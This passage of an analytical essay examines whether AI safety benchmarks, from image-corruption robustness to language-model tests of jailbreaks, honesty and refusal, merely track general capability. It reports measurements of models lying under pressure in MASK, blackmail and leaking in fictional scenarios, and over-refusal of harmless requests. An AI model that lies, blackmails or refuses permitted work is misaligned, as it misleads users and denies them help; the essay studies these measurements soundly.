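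Training against attacks usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photos. In Taori and colleagues' tests, it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by almost 14 points. Li and colleagues also list this loss of accuracy as a risk. A list that repeats one design at rising strengths will therefore tend to show a negative correlation, regardless of what happens when designs improve.

Improvements in design can have the opposite effect. Hendrycks and colleagues note that larger networks resist attacks better, and larger networks are usually more accurate as well. These invented figures show how the two effects combine:

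| Training against attacks | Small network: ordinary / under attack | Large network: ordinary / under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% / 0% | 78% / 1% |
| Moderate | 65% / 10% | 73% / 15% |
| Strong | 50% / 20% | 60% / 30% |

The rank correlation over all six networks is −66%. But in every row the more accurate network is also the more resistant one, so networks with equally strong training would give a positive correlation. The study's −41.8% probably mixes the two effects, and it would change if the study's list had fewer training strengths and more designs.

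Many of the networks had also trained against attacks far weaker than the one in the test. The test lets every colour value move by up to 8/255. Most of the networks had trained under a different rule, which limits the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of all the squared changes). A standard input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so the test attack can reach an overall size of

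$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12.2$$

The training limits under that rule ranged from 0.01 to 5, and 24 of the networks had a limit of 0.5 or less. These 24 probably score close to zero on the test, so tiny differences would determine their ranking. Only three networks were trained with the test's limit of 8/255.

Ren and colleagues had a good reason to use separate lists of networks. Ordinary networks nearly all fail under a strong attack, so their scores on the attack test would have barely differed. The attack-trained networks would have been just as unsuitable for ImageNet-A, because most are probably less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 and so fall on the flat part of the curve. Hendrycks and colleagues tested one such network on ImageNet-A, and it scored 1.68%, below the 2.17% of their ordinary ResNet-50. Still, the gap between the correlations of 97.9% and −41.8% partly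 reflects the choice of networks.

The negative correlation is therefore weak evidence that more capable classifiers are easier to attack. There is stronger evidence that accuracy doesn't make a classifier resistant to attack, because highly accurate ordinary networks fail when attacked. Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model also gives a reason to expect this, since an attacker who knows the network can choose the shift that lowers its accuracy most.

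Training on attacked images doesn't always reduce accuracy. AdvProp, which adds them to the training data, raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 38.1% to 44.7% in Li and colleagues' comparison. Among the networks trained without extra data in Taori and colleagues' study, the best one also used AdvProp. Neither result shows that networks trained with AdvProp can withstand an attack as strong as 8/255. But if a training method improved both accuracy and resistance to attacks, and developers adopted it widely, the correlation in a new list of networks could turn positive.

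### The missing correlation for ImageNet-C

Ren and colleagues report no correlation for ImageNet-C, so the 97.9% figure doesn't directly cover blur, noise or fog, but published scores allow a rough estimate for these corruptions. The first three rows below use eight networks from Hendrycks and Dietterich's original results: AlexNet, VGG-11, VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ResNeXt-50 and ResNeXt-101. The last row uses five versions of ResNet-50 from Taori and colleagues: one with standard training, one with AugMix, one with DeepAugment and AugMix, one trained on four of the ImageNet-C corruptions and one trained against attacks. All scores are oriented so that higher means more robust.

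| Networks | Corruption score | Rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight designs, ordinary training | mCE | 95% |
| The same eight | Relative mCE | 62% |
| The same, without DenseNet and the ResNeXts | Relative mCE | −30% |
| One design, five kinds of training | Accuracy on 38 corruptions | 20% |

With so few networks, only the 95% correlation is clearly different from zero. It suggests that among networks with different designs but the same kind of training, ImageNet-C tracks ordinary accuracy almost as closely as ImageNet-A does. The 20% correlation is far lower because data augmentation can raise accuracy on damaged photos without much changing accuracy on clean photos.

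Miller and colleagues plotted classifiers' accuracy on clean photos against their accuracy on each type of corruption. On CIFAR-10-C, eight of the 19 corruptions, including fog, snow, frost and defocus blur, showed a strong linear trend, with an R² of about 0.94 or more, while several others showed none. The paper reports more regular trends on ImageNet-C. An ordinary classifier's accuracy on clean photos is therefore a good guide to its accuracy on many kinds of corrupted ones.

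Taori and colleagues averaged accuracy over their 38 corruptions, including all of ImageNet-C's, and found several networks well above the trend for standard models. For example, general accuracy can't explain the large gain from combining DeepAugment with AugMix, which barely changed a ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy.

But the gains can be narrow. When Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on particular corruptions, the networks mostly became robust to those corruptions and few others. Training against adversarial attacks even reduced accuracy on some corruptions, such as lowered contrast. A higher average on ImageNet-C may therefore come from gains on a few corruptions similar to those in the training images.

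Augmentation helped much less on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet-C. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-50, AugMix raised accuracy from 2.2% to 3.8%, and CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training picture into another, raised it to 7.3%. Training on pictures repainted in artistic styles, which helps considerably with corruptions, added 0.13 percentage points. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that ResNet-50 models misclassified, so these small gains are weak evidence of what augmentation would do for a stronger network. But they show that a technique that works on ImageNet-C may not work on ImageNet-A.

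Ren and colleagues cite AugMix, a similar method called PixMix, and the paper that introduced DeepAugment as examples of differential safety progress. In their view, these methods made networks markedly more robust without necessarily making them more capable. So although the study treats ImageNet-A as a capability benchmark, its definition of safety progress allows for real progress on ImageNet-C. When a new design gets a better mCE, it has probably become more accurate in general. But if a developer trains a familiar design with a new method and its mCE improves while its ordinary accuracy stays the same, it has gained robustness to the corruptions tested.

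### The drift away from relative mCE

Relative mCE was supposed to make this distinction visible, but Ren and colleagues complain that later work moved towards scores that track capability more closely. They cite only the CLIP paper as an example.

CLIP is a doubtful example because OpenAI's best-known comparison matched it with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy. Matching the two networks controls for ordinary accuracy as well as any formula could.

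ImageNet-A shows the drift toward uncorrected accuracy more clearly. Dan Hendrycks helped create relative mCE and, in the same year, ImageNet-A, which uses plain accuracy without correcting for performance on ordinary photos. In 2020, Taori and colleagues wrote that papers typically argued for a robustness technique by showing higher accuracy on a robustness test. They found that in many cases the network had simply become better on ordinary photos too.

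Going back to relative mCE would not fully solve the problem. Among the eight networks above, it still has a 62% correlation with ordinary accuracy, and Ren and colleagues call a correlation low only if it is below 40%. Effective robustness does better because, by construction, it has almost no linear relation to ordinary accuracy among the standard models used to fit its trend. But unlike a plain accuracy score, it requires fitting a new trend for each test and each kind of training data.

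## What a capabilities correlation can and cannot prove

For image classifiers, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and resistance to attacks depended heavily on which networks were included. Ren and colleagues' results for language models may also depend on which models they included. Readers discussed this concern and other objections in the comments on the team's summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety website.

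### Newer models have had more safety training

One reader argued that a capabilities correlation reflects how AI has progressed more than it reflects the benchmark. Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers could also draw on more safety research. Capability and safety scores would then rise together even if neither affected the other. Six invented models show how this could happen:

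| | Older A | Older B | Older C | Newer D | Newer E | Newer F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 40 | 45 | 50 | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| Safety score | 34 | 30 | 32 | 64 | 60 | 62 |

The rank correlation is 0.66 over all six models but −0.5 within each generation. If better safety training produced the whole 30-point difference between the generations, a company that built a more capable model without that training would gain none of those points.

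More capable models now look less safe on benchmarks of weapons-related knowledge. The reader also predicted that this pattern would reverse if developers began removing such knowledge from new models. Anyone who wanted a benchmark to look less tied to capability could add models with special safety training to the sample.

One of the study's authors agreed that the correlations don't establish a causal or intrinsic connection, and said the team does not claim they will persist in more capable models. The author called them a practical starting point for finding out which safety problems will remain as models grow. An earlier draft had put more emphasis on the "model class", the mix of techniques used to produce a model. The author thinks the method makes most sense within one class, or even one family of models.

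This reply is good enough for forecasting, because a forecaster can use a correlation without knowing its cause, as long as whatever produced it continues. But the summary also advises leaving highly correlated properties to capabilities researchers. If truthfulness scores rose because safety researchers kept working on truthfulness, the scores might stop rising if those researchers followed this advice.

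Comparing models within one family is also hard in practice. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculates correlations separately for six developers' models. It measures capability by averaging standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, and compares it with two safety scores: how often a model avoids blackmail and leaking information in fictional scenarios, and how well it resists jailbreaks.

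| Developer | Models | Correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks | Correlation with resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | 0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

The signs differ between developers, as we would expect from the reader's argument. But four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so chance alone produces a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, one time in twelve. Restricting the comparison to one family removes some of the differences in training but leaves too few models to learn much from.

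*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) avoids this problem by testing the same ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, attacks succeeded less often where general test scores were higher (correlation −0.47). After the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. So a model was not noticeably safer in a language it handled unusually well. The −0.47 came from overall differences between models and between languages, which could include differences in safety training.

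### Steep and flat benchmarks

Another reader asked what Ren and colleagues meant by a benchmark's "slope", and found it a confusing thing to pair with the correlation. For an ordinary correlation $r$, the two are connected by

$$\text{slope} = r\,\frac{s_{\text{safety}}}{s_{\text{capability}}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of each score across models. Once we know the correlation, the slope adds information only about how widely the scores vary. The reader suggested reporting that variation directly, or else reporting only the slope, since a company can use a benchmark for safetywashing only if its scores rise a lot with capability.

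Suppose two benchmarks both have a correlation of 0.8 with capability, but models' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points on the first and 0.5 points on the second. An increase of one standard deviation in capability is then associated with a gain of 9.6 points on the first benchmark and 0.4 points on the second. If a new safety technique adds 3 points, a company could easily have got the same gain on the first benchmark from a somewhat more capable model. On the second, it would have needed an increase in capability of 7.5 standard deviations, so the gain clearly came from the technique.

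An author replied that the team had not thought closely about whether slopes were preferable, and had used correlations mainly to measure every benchmark the same way. The author agreed that variation between models was the more natural way to make the point. When that variation is small, a targeted technique will usually stand out, though not always.

The author also warned that scores can vary little for reasons unrelated to a benchmark's quality. One is that the test has become too easy. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, a suite that combines five safety benchmarks into one score. On three of its datasets, models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, and almost every model passed almost every item. Scores this high and uniform make a benchmark hard to use for safetywashing, but they also leave little room for a real safety technique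 to improve them.

Slope also matters when interpreting the 2024 results. Ren and colleagues note that MACHIAVELLI, the test of harmful choices in text games, has a low slope and that few models differ much on it. Its correlation of about −50% therefore comes largely from ranking models whose scores differ only slightly.

### How much 26 models can establish

The study's main results come from 26 chat models, and it treats a correlation below 40%, or 0.40, as low. We can estimate how far chance might move a correlation in a sample of this size. A standard approximation first converts the correlation to another scale:

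$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z \approx \sqrt{\frac{1+r^2/2}{n-3}}$$

For $r = 0.40$ and $n = 26$, $z$ is 0.424 with a standard error of 0.217. The range within 1.96 standard errors of $z$ is about 0 to 0.848, which converts to a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 0.69 for the correlation. A benchmark exactly on the threshold could therefore be unrelated to capability, or as closely related to it as the general benchmarks are to one another (67.5% on average).

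The same calculation for some of the study's results, assuming that all 26 models have a score, gives:

| Benchmark | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | 0.27 to 0.83 |
| Discrim-Eval | 0.33 | −0.07 to 0.64 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 | −0.12 to 0.61 |
| Sycophancy test | −0.67 | −0.85 to −0.34 |

With 26 models, the whole confidence interval lies above the 0.40 threshold only if the correlation is at least about 0.71, and below it only if the correlation is almost zero or negative. Correlations between about 0.02 and 0.70 are therefore too uncertain to place a benchmark on either side of the threshold. Narrowing the interval around a correlation of 0.40 to about 0.1 on each side would take about 265 models.

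This objection hardly weakens the study's strongest results. TruthfulQA, ETHICS, MT-Bench, GPQA and QuALITY all have correlations above 0.71. The separate analysis of base models gives similar figures for some tests, such as 69.7% for TruthfulQA and −65.6% for sycophancy, although the two analyses are not fully independent because many of the chat models were built from those base models. The claims about low positive correlations are weaker. Ren and colleagues conclude that the bias benchmarks they evaluated are generally not prone to safetywashing, but the intervals for Discrim-Eval and CrowS-Pairs extend above 0.60.

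These intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that the 26 models are unrelated, and many belong to the same few families. Researchers who use the results to choose which problems to work on need intervals because they are drawing conclusions about other models, including future ones. An interval isn't needed just to describe these 26 models.

Wang, Han and colleagues show how misleading a small sample can be. Among their first seven models, those that did better at recognising harmless behaviour were less likely to refuse harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

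### Raising a safety score without raising capability

A high correlation doesn't show that two scores measure the same property. In this invented example, developers apply a safety technique to five models, which adds 15 points to each safety score and leaves capability unchanged:

| Model | Capability | Safety without technique | Safety with technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 42 | 57 |
| Q | 50 | 50 | 65 |
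| R | 60 | 63 | 78 |
| S | 70 | 61 | 76 |
| T | 80 | 75 | 90 |

Only R and S are out of order, by one rank each, so the rank correlation is $1 - (6 \times 2)/(5 \times 24) = 0.9$ both with and without the technique. Yet the technique works, because Q scores higher on safety with it than S does without it, although S is 20 points more capable. Even if we pool all ten versions of the models, the correlation is 0.74, far above the study's threshold.

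Safety scores can vary more among equally capable models than a Pearson correlation of 0.9 between safety and capability seems to imply. If the relation is linear, the standard deviation of safety scores among equally capable models is $\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 0.44$ times the standard deviation among all models. For example, if the standard deviation is 10 points among all models, it is about 4.4 points among equally capable ones.

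Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration on a single model, even though it correlates with accuracy across models.

The worry about safetywashing still holds despite this objection, because it concerns comparisons between different models. Suppose a company replaces Q with T and uses the technique only on T. Its safety score rises from 50 to 90. The technique accounts for 15 of those 40 points and greater capability for 25, but the company can credit all 40 to its safety work. Outsiders can't tell the difference unless they also know T's score without the technique. A high correlation is therefore a good reason to ask for that score, but if the comparison shows that the technique improves T's safety score, the correlation is a poor reason to dismiss it.

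### Low correlations from poor tests

A benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would have a capabilities correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that a benchmark is good. Noise weakens correlations in a predictable way:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Reliability here is the share of the variation in safety scores that reflects real differences between models. The formula assumes the capabilities score has no noise. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliability is 0.2, the observed correlation is 0.36, which would count as low in the study.

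Wang, Han and colleagues checked how consistent each test was by correlating models' scores on its two halves. After a standard correction for the halves being shorter than the full test, the correlation was at least 0.96 on most tests, but only 0.70 on the blackmail and leaking scenarios.

A test can also be reliable and still reward the wrong thing. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang, Han and colleagues examined, a model labels each of 571 records of AI systems carrying out tasks as safe or unsafe. The model can be scored by specificity, the share of safe records it labels safe, or by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe records. Among 20 models, specificity had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU, compared with 0.71 for balanced accuracy.

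Specificity would give the lowest capabilities correlation, but a model that labels every record safe has perfect specificity and detects no danger. Recognising danger takes some ability, so a good test of it may well correlate with capability. The benchmark's official score has the opposite flaw, because a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with usable answers.

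### Separating the abilities behind one score

More recent studies look at answers to individual questions as well as total scores. Most of them use item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. In its common form, the probability that a model gives the answer a benchmark counts as correct or safe is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. If $b = 1$ and $a = 2$, a model with an ability of 1 passes half the time and one with an ability of 2 passes 88% of the time. Researchers estimate all three numbers from a table of which models passed which questions.

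In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published a large analysis of this kind, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues). The researchers ran up to 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete scores. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together.

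One factor explained 47% of the variation in abilities and fitted badly. Two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The researchers settled on three and named them after the benchmarks most closely related to each:

- Refusal strictness: HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which reward refusing harmful requests, and in the opposite direction OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises refusing harmless ones
- Truthfulness: TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer
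- Contextual harm: AdvBench and Health-ORSC

Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm but only 0.01 with truthfulness. Ability on OR-Bench-Hard correlated negatively with ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (−0.67 to −0.77). A developer can therefore raise a model's score on some safety benchmarks, while lowering its score on OR-Bench-Hard, by making it refuse more requests of every kind.

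Fonseca Rivera and colleagues advise some caution about the factor names. Do-Not-Answer, for example, falls under truthfulness even though it tests refusal of harmful requests. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by a program that searches for set phrases, so the third factor may partly reflect the scoring method. Some statistical criteria support two factors and others support three, and the researchers regard only "at least two" as firmly established.

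This study didn't find a general capability factor, but it could hardly have identified one because it included no general benchmarks for comparison. A single factor fit the data poorly, which is evidence against all eight benchmarks measuring one thing, whether capability or safety. But one of the three factors could still be closely related to capability. Truthfulness is the obvious candidate, although Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored written answers, and in the 2024 study the truthfulness of written answers was much less closely tied to capability than multiple-choice results were.

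*BenchMIRT*, released by the research institute Ai2 in September 2026, does include general benchmarks. It uses results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six that test reasoning and ten that test safety. The method estimates several abilities for each model, and how strongly each question separates models by each ability (its discrimination). Researchers can use these estimates to see whether a question separates models by their reasoning, their safety or both.

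Ai2 ran BenchMIRT without labeling the benchmarks by type. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety, and the same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated it. The first resembles a general capability factor, while most tests of jailbreaks and harmful content follow the separate safety dimension. The result partly reflects the choice of benchmarks, since a collection without reasoning tests could not have produced a clear reasoning dimension.

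Several details agree with the 2024 study. WMDP, which gives higher scores to models that lack dangerous knowledge, was more strongly related to reasoning than to safety, and models that reasoned better scored worse on it. BBQ, the test of social bias, was also mainly related to reasoning. For example, one of its questions describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi, and a model has to keep track of who did what before any stereotype matters.

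Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, reached the same conclusion about BBQ's accuracy score using a different method. They ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that the BBQ ranking resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for new models.

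BenchMIRT can also show that prompts within a single benchmark measure different things. In WildJailbreak, the harmful prompts mostly measure safety, while the harmless ones, which check for unnecessary refusals, mostly measure reasoning. In HarmBench, requests for help with crimes measure safety, but requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics measure it much less.

Stewart and colleagues found a similar division in HarmBench using 81 AI models. They hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. A simple statistical model with one ability gave the true outcomes a typical probability of about 63%. Using separate abilities for direct requests, requests with added context and copyright requests raised this to 77%. A more flexible statistical model with one ability reached 72%, so much of the gap between 63% and 77% came from the simple model's limitations, but separate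 abilities still predicted best.

A benchmark's capabilities correlation averages over all its questions. If half of them track capability closely and the other half don't, the overall correlation will be moderate and won't describe either half well.

### Honesty and accuracy in MASK

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), several of whom co-wrote the 2024 study, built the kind of honesty-only test they had recommended in that study. *The MASK Benchmark* defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes and is meant to mislead. It treats an answer as a belief if the model gives it consistently when it has no incentive to say anything else.

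Each of the 1,500 examples is about a checkable fact. The model first gets a prompt that pressures it to misstate the fact, such as a request to write a press statement for a company. It separately gets neutral questions about the same fact three times, with two further checks for yes-or-no facts, to establish what it believes. Another language model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief contradicts the truth. The test therefore measures honesty separately from accuracy. In a sample of 150 examples, the automatic verdicts on lying agreed with human ones 86.4% of the time.

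Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. By the approximation above, the 95% interval for honesty runs from about −81% to −25%. This test therefore clearly distinguishes honesty from accuracy, even though the two are easy to confuse in TruthfulQA.

The negative figure is partly a result of the scoring. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so it also gives credit for evasive answers and for having no belief to contradict:

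| | Lies | Explicitly honest | Honesty score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 86.9% | 23.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 73.4% | 82.2% |

The small Llama model has the better honesty score, but Claude is explicitly honest more than three times as often. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues addressed this by excluding the examples on which a model had no consistent belief. The correlation between honesty and computation remained negative but weakened. It disappeared under a stricter score that counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts. There is good evidence that scale did not make these models more honest, but weaker evidence that it made them less honest.

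MASK also includes a real example of the hypothetical technique above. Adding an instruction to be honest raised Llama-2-7B's honesty score by 12.2 points and Llama-2-13B's by 8.8. The instruction doesn't change the network, so greater capability can't explain the gains.

### Correlations on newer models

No later study repeats the whole 2024 analysis on newer models, but several report comparable figures. The largest set comes from Wang, Han and colleagues, who began with models from 2024 and 2025 and later added others. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models with access to tools tend to take harmful actions in areas such as cybersecurity. In this table, a positive correlation means more capable models looked safer.

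| Study | Safety score | Models | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Han and colleagues, first group | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | 21 | −0.44 |
| Wang, Han and colleagues, enlarged group | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | 40 | −0.16 |
| Wang, Han and colleagues, first group | Resisting jailbreaks | 21 | 0.08 |
| Wang, Han and colleagues, enlarged group | Resisting jailbreaks | 41 | 0.34 |
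| *PropensityBench* | Avoiding harmful actions | not comparable | 0.10 |
| *XL-SafetyBench* | Resisting attacks in ten languages | 10 | 0.47 |

The 2024 study found negative correlations for jailbreaks, while the newer ones are positive. The difference may reflect better safety training in recent capable models, as the first reader predicted, but the studies also used different prompts and measures of capability. It could also be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the enlarged group runs from 0.03 to 0.60, and Wang, Han and colleagues could not rule out that the change between their own two groups was accidental.

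All the scores in this table measure how models behave. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggested that tests of behaviour are less tied to capability than tests of knowledge, and most of these results fit. The newer results for tests of understanding also fit. R-Judge's balanced accuracy correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, and BBQ scores track reasoning scores in two separate analyses. The broad division from 2024 between the two kinds of test has held up better than the individual correlations, which vary with the models, the scoring rule and the measure of capability.

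## Whether this robustness should count as safety progress

Suppose a new image classifier makes a third fewer mistakes in fog than the old one, only because it is a larger network. An engineer who wants to put it in a car will call this safety progress. A researcher may answer that any larger network would have done about as well, so nobody has learned anything about safety. A funder may agree with the engineer and still refuse to pay for such work, because companies will build larger networks anyway.

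All three can accept the same scores and correlations. They disagree because "safety progress" can mean different things:

- fewer failures in use, whatever the reason for the improvement
- improvement beyond the default course, meaning more than gains in general capability would have brought by themselves (the 2024 study's "differential safety progress")
- a good use of scarce effort, meaning that safety researchers could not easily do more good by working on something else

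### How robustness entered the safety agenda

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists distribution shift as one of five research problems related to accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poorly designed machine learning systems. Its running example is a cleaning robot. A robot that learned its job on factory floors may use harsh materials that do a lot of harm in an office, and one that has never seen a pet may try to wash one with soap.

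Amodei and colleagues want a system to often perform well when its input differs from its training data, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or request human help. They had seen speech recognisers trained on clear recordings do very badly on noisy ones while still reporting high confidence. Neither the mCE nor accuracy on ImageNet-A measures whether a classifier can detect that it is performing badly.

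Five years later, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, made robustness the first of four problem areas, ahead of monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which covers wider risks such as cyberattacks. They were more interested in rare and extreme events than in everyday image damage. A stop sign, for example, may be tilted, half hidden or shown on an LED panel, and a driver should ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. They asked for benchmarks with "wild" shifts that cause large drops in accuracy, which would rule out benchmarks with mild shifts, such as ImageNet-V2.

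"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" defines safety research with a focus on problems that greater capability would make worse, or that would become harder during the 2020s for other reasons. It suggests that rare events might meet this condition because future systems would work in larger and more connected environments. The paper therefore does not treat robustness as something that will improve by itself.

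Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue for a broader definition. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight groups by the risk they address. The largest group was "noise and outliers", and one of the two papers they chose to represent it presents a benchmark for corruption robustness, evidently ImageNet-C. They regard AI safety as a continuation of older safety engineering and compare work on robustness to reliability engineering in aviation and nuclear power. By this definition, corruption robustness is safety research even if it rises with accuracy.

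The count supports the definition less than it seems to. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", so they were bound to find many on robustness. They discarded papers that gave no safety motivation, but the worry about safetywashing is that researchers give such motivations too easily. Their review is good evidence of how researchers use the word "safety", but it can't show whether they use it well.

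### Accidents depend on the level of performance

It makes no difference to a pedestrian in fog whether a car's classifier improved through a new training method or a larger network. On ImageNet-C's foggy photos, ResNet-50 makes about 541 mistakes per 1,000 and VGG-11 about 688. A developer choosing between them should care about all 147 extra mistakes, including those explained by VGG-11's lower general accuracy. Relative mCE and effective robustness are the wrong scores for this choice because they remove the mistakes that general accuracy explains.

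This is the best argument for counting robustness as safety progress, and nothing in the 2024 study refutes it. The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) also pairs particular causes of distribution shift with particular safety problems, and argues that methods for handling each shift can help with the corresponding safety problem.

But fewer mistakes per photo doesn't always mean less harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, break risk down into three parts:

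$$\text{risk} = \text{hazard} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{vulnerability}$$

The multiplication signs only indicate that the parts interact. Robustness reduces vulnerability, but it can increase exposure if people respond by using the system more. If a company replaces VGG-11 with ResNet-50 and then processes 27% more foggy photos, it will make as many mistakes as before. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention a similar objection, that safety research in general may create a false sense of security and lead companies to release models earlier. They reply that many companies at the time clearly had no credible safety effort, but that the field should guard against this problem in the future.

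The level of performance on these tests is also still low by the standards of safety engineering. Hendrycks and Mazeika express reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability $p$ has

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. In fog, ResNet-50 has 0.27 nines. The averaged CLIP network of Wortsman and colleagues, with 79.9% on ImageNet-A, has 0.70. To reach four nines, it would have to make about 2,000 times fewer mistakes. A car combines many video frames and several sensors, so its accident rate is not its error rate on single photos. Still, a gain from 0.3 to 0.7 nines is a long way from making a system safe to rely on.

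Some methods also make a classifier's confidence a better indicator of when it is failing. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) trained four network designs on mixtures of simply edited pictures and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, the small-picture version of ImageNet-C. They measured the error rate and the calibration error, which is the typical gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

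| Training | Error, clean pictures | Error, damaged pictures | Calibration error, clean pictures | Calibration error, damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4% | 29.0% | 5.7% | 23.0% |
| Against attacks | 17.3% | 27.2% | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% | 3.6% | 8.5% |

AugMix did better on both of Amodei and colleagues' requirements, accuracy and calibration. Training against attacks hardly reduced mistakes on damaged pictures, but it halved the calibration error on them. The two requirements can therefore improve separately, so a developer who reports only accuracy doesn't show whether calibration improved.

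Evidence of fewer failures should ideally come from use as well as from test sets. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares the definitions of three of the 2016 problems with real cases, looking for difficulties that the technical framework leaves out. A lower mCE is a reason to expect fewer failures, but a company whose product is already on the road can count the failures that occur.

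### Progress beyond the default course

Hendrycks and Mazeika do not think a higher safety score is enough. They are concerned with existential risk, meaning anything that could permanently limit humanity's potential, and they argue that general capability has mixed effects on it. A more intelligent model can avoid more failures, but it is not necessarily more honest or kind, and it can do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it.

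In an invented example, model A scores 50 on both a safety test and a capability test, model B scores 60 on safety and 50 on capability, and model C scores 60 on both. Hendrycks and Mazeika would call B a clear improvement on A. They would not say the same of C, because its extra capability could cancel the safety benefit. They call such a capability gain a "capabilities externality".

They recommend that researchers measure a method's effect on both a safety score and a score that tracks general capability, such as ImageNet accuracy. A method makes differential progress if it improves the balance between the two. More cautious researchers can aim for methods that barely affect capability.

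AugMix is a good test of this rule. For each training picture, it builds three chains of one to three random edits, such as rotations or shifts. It mixes the three results in random proportions, then mixes in the original. During training, it also penalises the network for giving different answers to the original and to two edited versions. Hendrycks and colleagues removed edits that resembled ImageNet-C's corruptions, including changes in brightness and contrast. A ResNet-50 trained this way had an mCE of 68.4, compared with 80.6 for standard training.

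AugMix also lowered the error on undamaged photos, from 23.9% to 22.4%, so part of the gain may come from better general accuracy. Two networks from the original ImageNet-C results allow a rough correction. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by 8.0 points and the error on undamaged photos by 6.3, or about 1.3 points of mCE for each point of error. At that rate, better general accuracy accounts for about 2 points of AugMix's 12-point drop in mCE. The other 10 are differential progress. Corruption error fell for all fifteen corruptions, by between 7 points for brightness and 21 for contrast.

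Comparisons like this need a baseline from the same laboratory. The original ImageNet-C paper reports an mCE of 76.7 for a ResNet-50, almost 4 points better than the baseline in *AugMix*, although both models had a 23.9% error on undamaged photos. A developer could therefore appear to gain almost 4 points just by choosing the weaker baseline.

AugMix clearly improves the balance, but it narrowly misses the more cautious standard because it also makes the network slightly more accurate overall. Ren and colleagues agree that it counts as safety progress. They criticise ImageNet-A but cite AugMix, PixMix and *The Many Faces of Robustness* as differential progress, so they do not object to corruption robustness as such. Their endorsement is not independent, because Dan Hendrycks co-wrote all three papers and their 2024 study, but the figures for AugMix support it.

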